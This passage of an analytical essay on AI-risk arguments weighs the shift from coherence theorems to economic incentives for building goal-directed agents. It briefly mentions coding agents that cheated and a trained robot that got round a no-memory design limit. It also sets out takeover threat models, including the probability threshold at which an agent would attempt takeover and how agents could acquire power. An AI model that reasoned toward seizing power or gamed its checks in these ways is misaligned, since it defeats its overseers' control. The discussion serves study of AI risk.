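*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 > *u*, or simply *p* > *u*.

An office agent that cares only about its assigned tasks, and expects to finish 95% of them, would need a better than 95% chance of success to attempt a takeover. An agent that wants as much money as possible might value its present prospects only 1% as much as owning everything, so it would accept a 2% chance. The danger therefore depends on how open-ended the agent's goal is as well as how capable it is, and customers who ask for "as much as possible" are asking for the riskier kind of agent.

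Tarsney's reply is the best available answer to Thorstad because it shows when even a modest form of instrumental convergence would matter. Tarsney says that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. But Tarsney acknowledges that the reply treats the agent's final goals as unknown and doesn't show that real training would produce anything like random goals, and that an agent might intrinsically dislike seeking power.

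One agent's power also doesn't always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that whoever speaks first gets their way. Each friend has absolute power over the toppings without reducing anyone else's. Agents have reason to compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

The most important limit of the proofs here is that they assume expected utility maximisers, and the economic argument does not show that developers will build them. Anyone who uses the economic argument to defend the case for AI risk has to argue that commercial agents will be close enough to maximisers, at least when they could gain a great deal of power.

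### What the sale of agents confirms

In other respects the economic argument is a clear improvement. People can check it by looking at what companies build and what customers use, without settling whether rational preferences must be complete or continuous. It has also had some success, since developers have moved in the direction Gwern predicted.

That success confirms the third premise in the outline of the economic argument, that some developers will build agents. It also supports the second, that developers expect to gain by doing so, and partly supports the first, that agents are more useful than other systems for some of the work people want done. It is much weaker evidence about whether the most powerful future systems will be agents, and almost no evidence about whether those agents will pursue goals persistently enough, and across enough situations, for instrumental convergence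 to apply.

The difference is easy to miss because the people who predicted commercial agents often predicted dangerous ones as well. But Drexler also expected agents to be among the available products, and Grace's account of moderate agency allows for large sales. Suppose someone is evenly divided between two theories. On one, the market will eventually demand dangerously persistent agents, and on the other it will stop at a safer level. If the first theory gave a 95% chance of today's products and the second gave 90%, then seeing those products should raise the probability of the first only to

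0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%.

Telling the theories apart would require knowing what happens as agents get harder and longer jobs, and whether customers object when an agent goes beyond its instructions.

Economic incentives also strengthen the case for risk by explaining how agents might come to have power, which the coherence argument did not do. Bales and colleagues point out that people may hand over power voluntarily because capable systems are useful, as when a military lets AI control its drones. Similarly, an agent that a company had given access to its bank account would not need an ingenious plan to get it. Software is also cheap to copy, so a large population of agents could hold considerable power collectively even if no single one was extraordinary. Finally, competition could lead companies to release systems before making them safe.

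The same incentives provide some protection, since a company that caused a catastrophe would also destroy its own business. This works only if the company can recognise a dangerous system before releasing it, which Bales and colleagues think may be difficult.

Whether someone should worry more or less after exchanging one argument for the other depends on what they believed before. Imagine a person who gave the coherence argument a 50% chance of being right, and thought that if it was right, powerful AI would certainly be a dangerous kind of agent. The person now rejects it. They think there is a 95% chance that developers will build powerful agents, and a 60% chance that agents built for the market will be dangerous. Multiplying the two gives 57%. If the person had relied on coherence alone, their estimate has gone up from 50%. If they had taken both arguments into account from the start,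 it has fallen from

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.6 = 78.5%.

These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. If someone already relied on the replacement argument, losing the original can only weaken their case for AI risk. For someone who didn't, the result depends mostly on the 60% figure, which the record of agent sales does little to establish.

### Building something else

Rohin Shah thinks the main benefit of the change is that it opens up more ways to avoid the danger. If every capable system must have a goal as a matter of mathematics, the only way to make one safe is to get its goal exactly right. But if people give AI systems goals because goals are useful, they can also look for equally useful systems without goals. Shah's *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* says that economic efficiency makes goal-directed AI likely by default, but that this is "not set in stone".

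The point affected Shah's own work. Shah entered the field thinking that the problem was to give AI the right utility function, and so worked on inferring people's values from their behaviour even when their biases are unknown. There are proofs that this is impossible without further assumptions. Researchers have to keep trying anyway if they believe that every advanced AI must maximise something, but otherwise they can work on other designs.

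Shah suggests several, including systems of AI services like Drexler's. Another is a system that takes goals from people in ordinary language and interprets them with common sense. If its user gave it a new goal, it would not resist the change in order to finish the old one, because it would understand that nobody wanted that. One could describe such a system as maximising how well it follows instructions, but Shah prefers not to, because that description suggests that a small error in the goal would be disastrous. The hope is to build systems for which the question of a slightly wrong utility function doesn't arise.

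Shah did not claim to know how to build these systems, but his suggestion has held up fairly well. Many of today's agents take goals in plain language and usually stop when someone tells them to. If that behaviour lasts as they become more capable, companies may be able to sell agents unlike the kind the coherence argument described. Shah has since said he does not believe that avoiding goal-directed AI is the best way to solve the alignment problem, so his argument is best read as a reason to explore alternatives.

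Wei Dai's reply, that competition may push the alternatives back towards agents, still applies. Dai also pointed out that researchers already have a body of theory about goal-directed agents, which might one day let them prove that a particular agent is safe. They have almost no such theory for the alternatives. Shah also wanted a formal theory but doubted there was time to develop one, and thought an adequate informal solution would probably do.

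Developers can avoid agentic AI by building something else only if the system stays as they intended. *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* (Krueger, 2019) discusses the idea that AI systems tend to become more like rational agents as they become more capable, even if nobody tries to make them so. If that is true, a developer who decides not to build an agent might get one anyway.

An example from the discussion shows how a design limit can fail. OpenAI trained a simulated robot whose controlling network had no memory. The developers came to believe that in some cases the robot was storing information in the position of its arms. The robot was not a rational agent in any demanding sense, but training had produced a way around a restriction that seemed to be part of the design, even though nobody had asked for a substitute for memory.

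Krueger takes convergent rationality seriously but considers people's incentives to build goal-directed agents a larger and more important source of risk. In the same discussion, the researcher Steven Byrnes argues that it is hard to stop people from deliberately building such agents. People have real-world goals, such as curing Alzheimer's disease, and an agent is generally the best way to achieve them until it becomes too powerful to control. Even if everyone in the discussion agreed not to build one, it would be hard to get the whole world to hold back forever.

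If Krueger is right, the failure of the coherence argument removes the less important reason for concern. The remedy would also be harder than Shah's contrast might suggest. Because the pressure is economic rather than mathematical, developers can choose not to build agentic AI, but they and every capable competitor would have to keep making that choice, and someone would have to monitor data centres to check that they did.

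Another researcher, Abram Demski, argued that people shouldn't dismiss convergent rationality just because it seems probably false. Even a 1% chance that it is true would matter for a safety plan that depended on its being false. Krueger accepted most of this but did not think researchers should always aim for high confidence, because making a risky but popular method somewhat safer may reduce the total danger more than perfecting a safe method that few developers will use.

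### The charge of ad hoc rescue

A sceptic might suspect that the economic argument only serves to save a conclusion whose original support had failed. Philosophers of science call such a move ad hoc. For Karl Popper, a change to a theory is ad hoc when it protects the theory from refutation but has no testable consequences of its own. Suppose someone predicts that a medicine will cure a cold in three days and, when it fails, says that it works only on colds that are ready for it. Unless there is some other way to identify those colds, no result could count against the new claim.

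Imre Lakatos judged research programmes by how their theories change over time. He called a programme progressive if its changes lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if its supporters keep adjusting it to fit facts that other people have already found.

The dates are the simplest evidence against the charge.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2007 | Omohundro argues that self-improving AI will become a rational agent |
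| 2011 | Tallinn tells Karnofsky that competing groups will be under pressure to stop waiting for human instructions |
| 2012 | Karnofsky answers the argument that people will build agents anyway, to gain power before rivals do |
| 2016 | Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tools |
| 2018 | Shah publishes the critique of coherence arguments |
| 2019 | Shah sets out economic and other reasons to expect goal-directed AI |
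| 2021 | Carlsmith makes incentives a separate premise and gives it a probability |

People were making the economic argument at least seven years before Shah's critique, so they can't have invented it in response. They were answering people who thought that developers would build tools rather than agents. The argument passes Popper's test, because it could fail if customers rejected agents, and it does reasonably well on Lakatos's, because Gwern's prediction came before the products.

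A weaker form of the charge still holds. Even an old argument can be used for convenience, if people start to rely on it only when their favourite one fails. When Shah's critique appeared, one reader said that the more pressing problem had always been other people's incentive to build goal-directed AI. Shah replied that many people did seem to assume that a superintelligent system must have a utility function, and that this assumption had brought Shah into the field. So some people did change their argument, while others had held the economic view all along.

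Ngo (2019) writes in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* that if a field keeps its conclusions while its reasons change, that is "a warning sign for motivated cognition", or reasoning towards a conclusion one already wants. Ngo had noticed at a conference that people gave at least six distinct arguments for working on AI safety, including that superintelligent AI will maximise some utility function because doing otherwise is irrational, and that economic pressure will lead companies to deploy AI before they can align it properly.

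Ngo also gives a comparison, credited to Beth Barnes, that supports the opposite conclusion. Before nuclear weapons existed, people might have worried that someone would use one deliberately, that one would go off by accident, that one would start a far larger chain reaction than expected, or that the weapons would destabilise politics. These reasons differ, and one turned out to be wrong, but the overall concern was reasonable.

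Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, also from 2019, describes a different change. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had assumed that AI would probably improve in a sudden jump, leaving one system far ahead of everything else and no time to correct mistakes. Later writers dropped the assumption of a sudden jump and argued that badly aligned AI could gradually take over the economy. Adamczewski found that the newer arguments were generally less detailed than the old ones. The essay shows that more than one part of the original case changed at about the same time, but it is only indirect evidence here because it is not about the move from coherence to incentives.

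The two changes also affect each other. If companies sell a long series of gradually improving agents, they should see many small failures before a large one, which gives them chances to correct the problem. One response to Adamczewski was that companies might not take those chances, because a somewhat misaligned system can still be useful enough to keep selling. This is also an economic argument. As a mild example, customers continued to use coding agents that cheated.

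In the comments on Ngo's essay, a reader who had been involved from the early days objected that many of the supposedly new arguments were old ones that people had neglected to write up. Ngo then offered three explanations for the changes: newcomers had rejected the original arguments and found their own, the original proponents had changed their minds, or people had only changed their emphasis. Ngo counted the first two as weak evidence against the importance of AI safety.

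All three probably apply to the argument about agency. Shah was a newcomer who rejected the coherence argument and then stated the economic one. Yudkowsky is one of the main sources of the coherence argument, but the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* now gives commercial demand as one reason why AI companies are making their systems agents. It also claims that training makes the systems more driven. This looks more like a change of emphasis than a change of mind.

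Another reader replied to Ngo that even an important field will revise its arguments, so revisions count against it only if there are more than one would expect. The size of the effect depends on how much more often unsound fields revise their arguments. If a sound field replaces a leading argument within ten years 50% of the time, and an unsound one does so 70% of the time, then someone with 50% confidence that the field is sound should lower it to about 42% after seeing such a replacement. That drop is a reason to examine the new argument more carefully, but it is much too small to decide the matter by itself.
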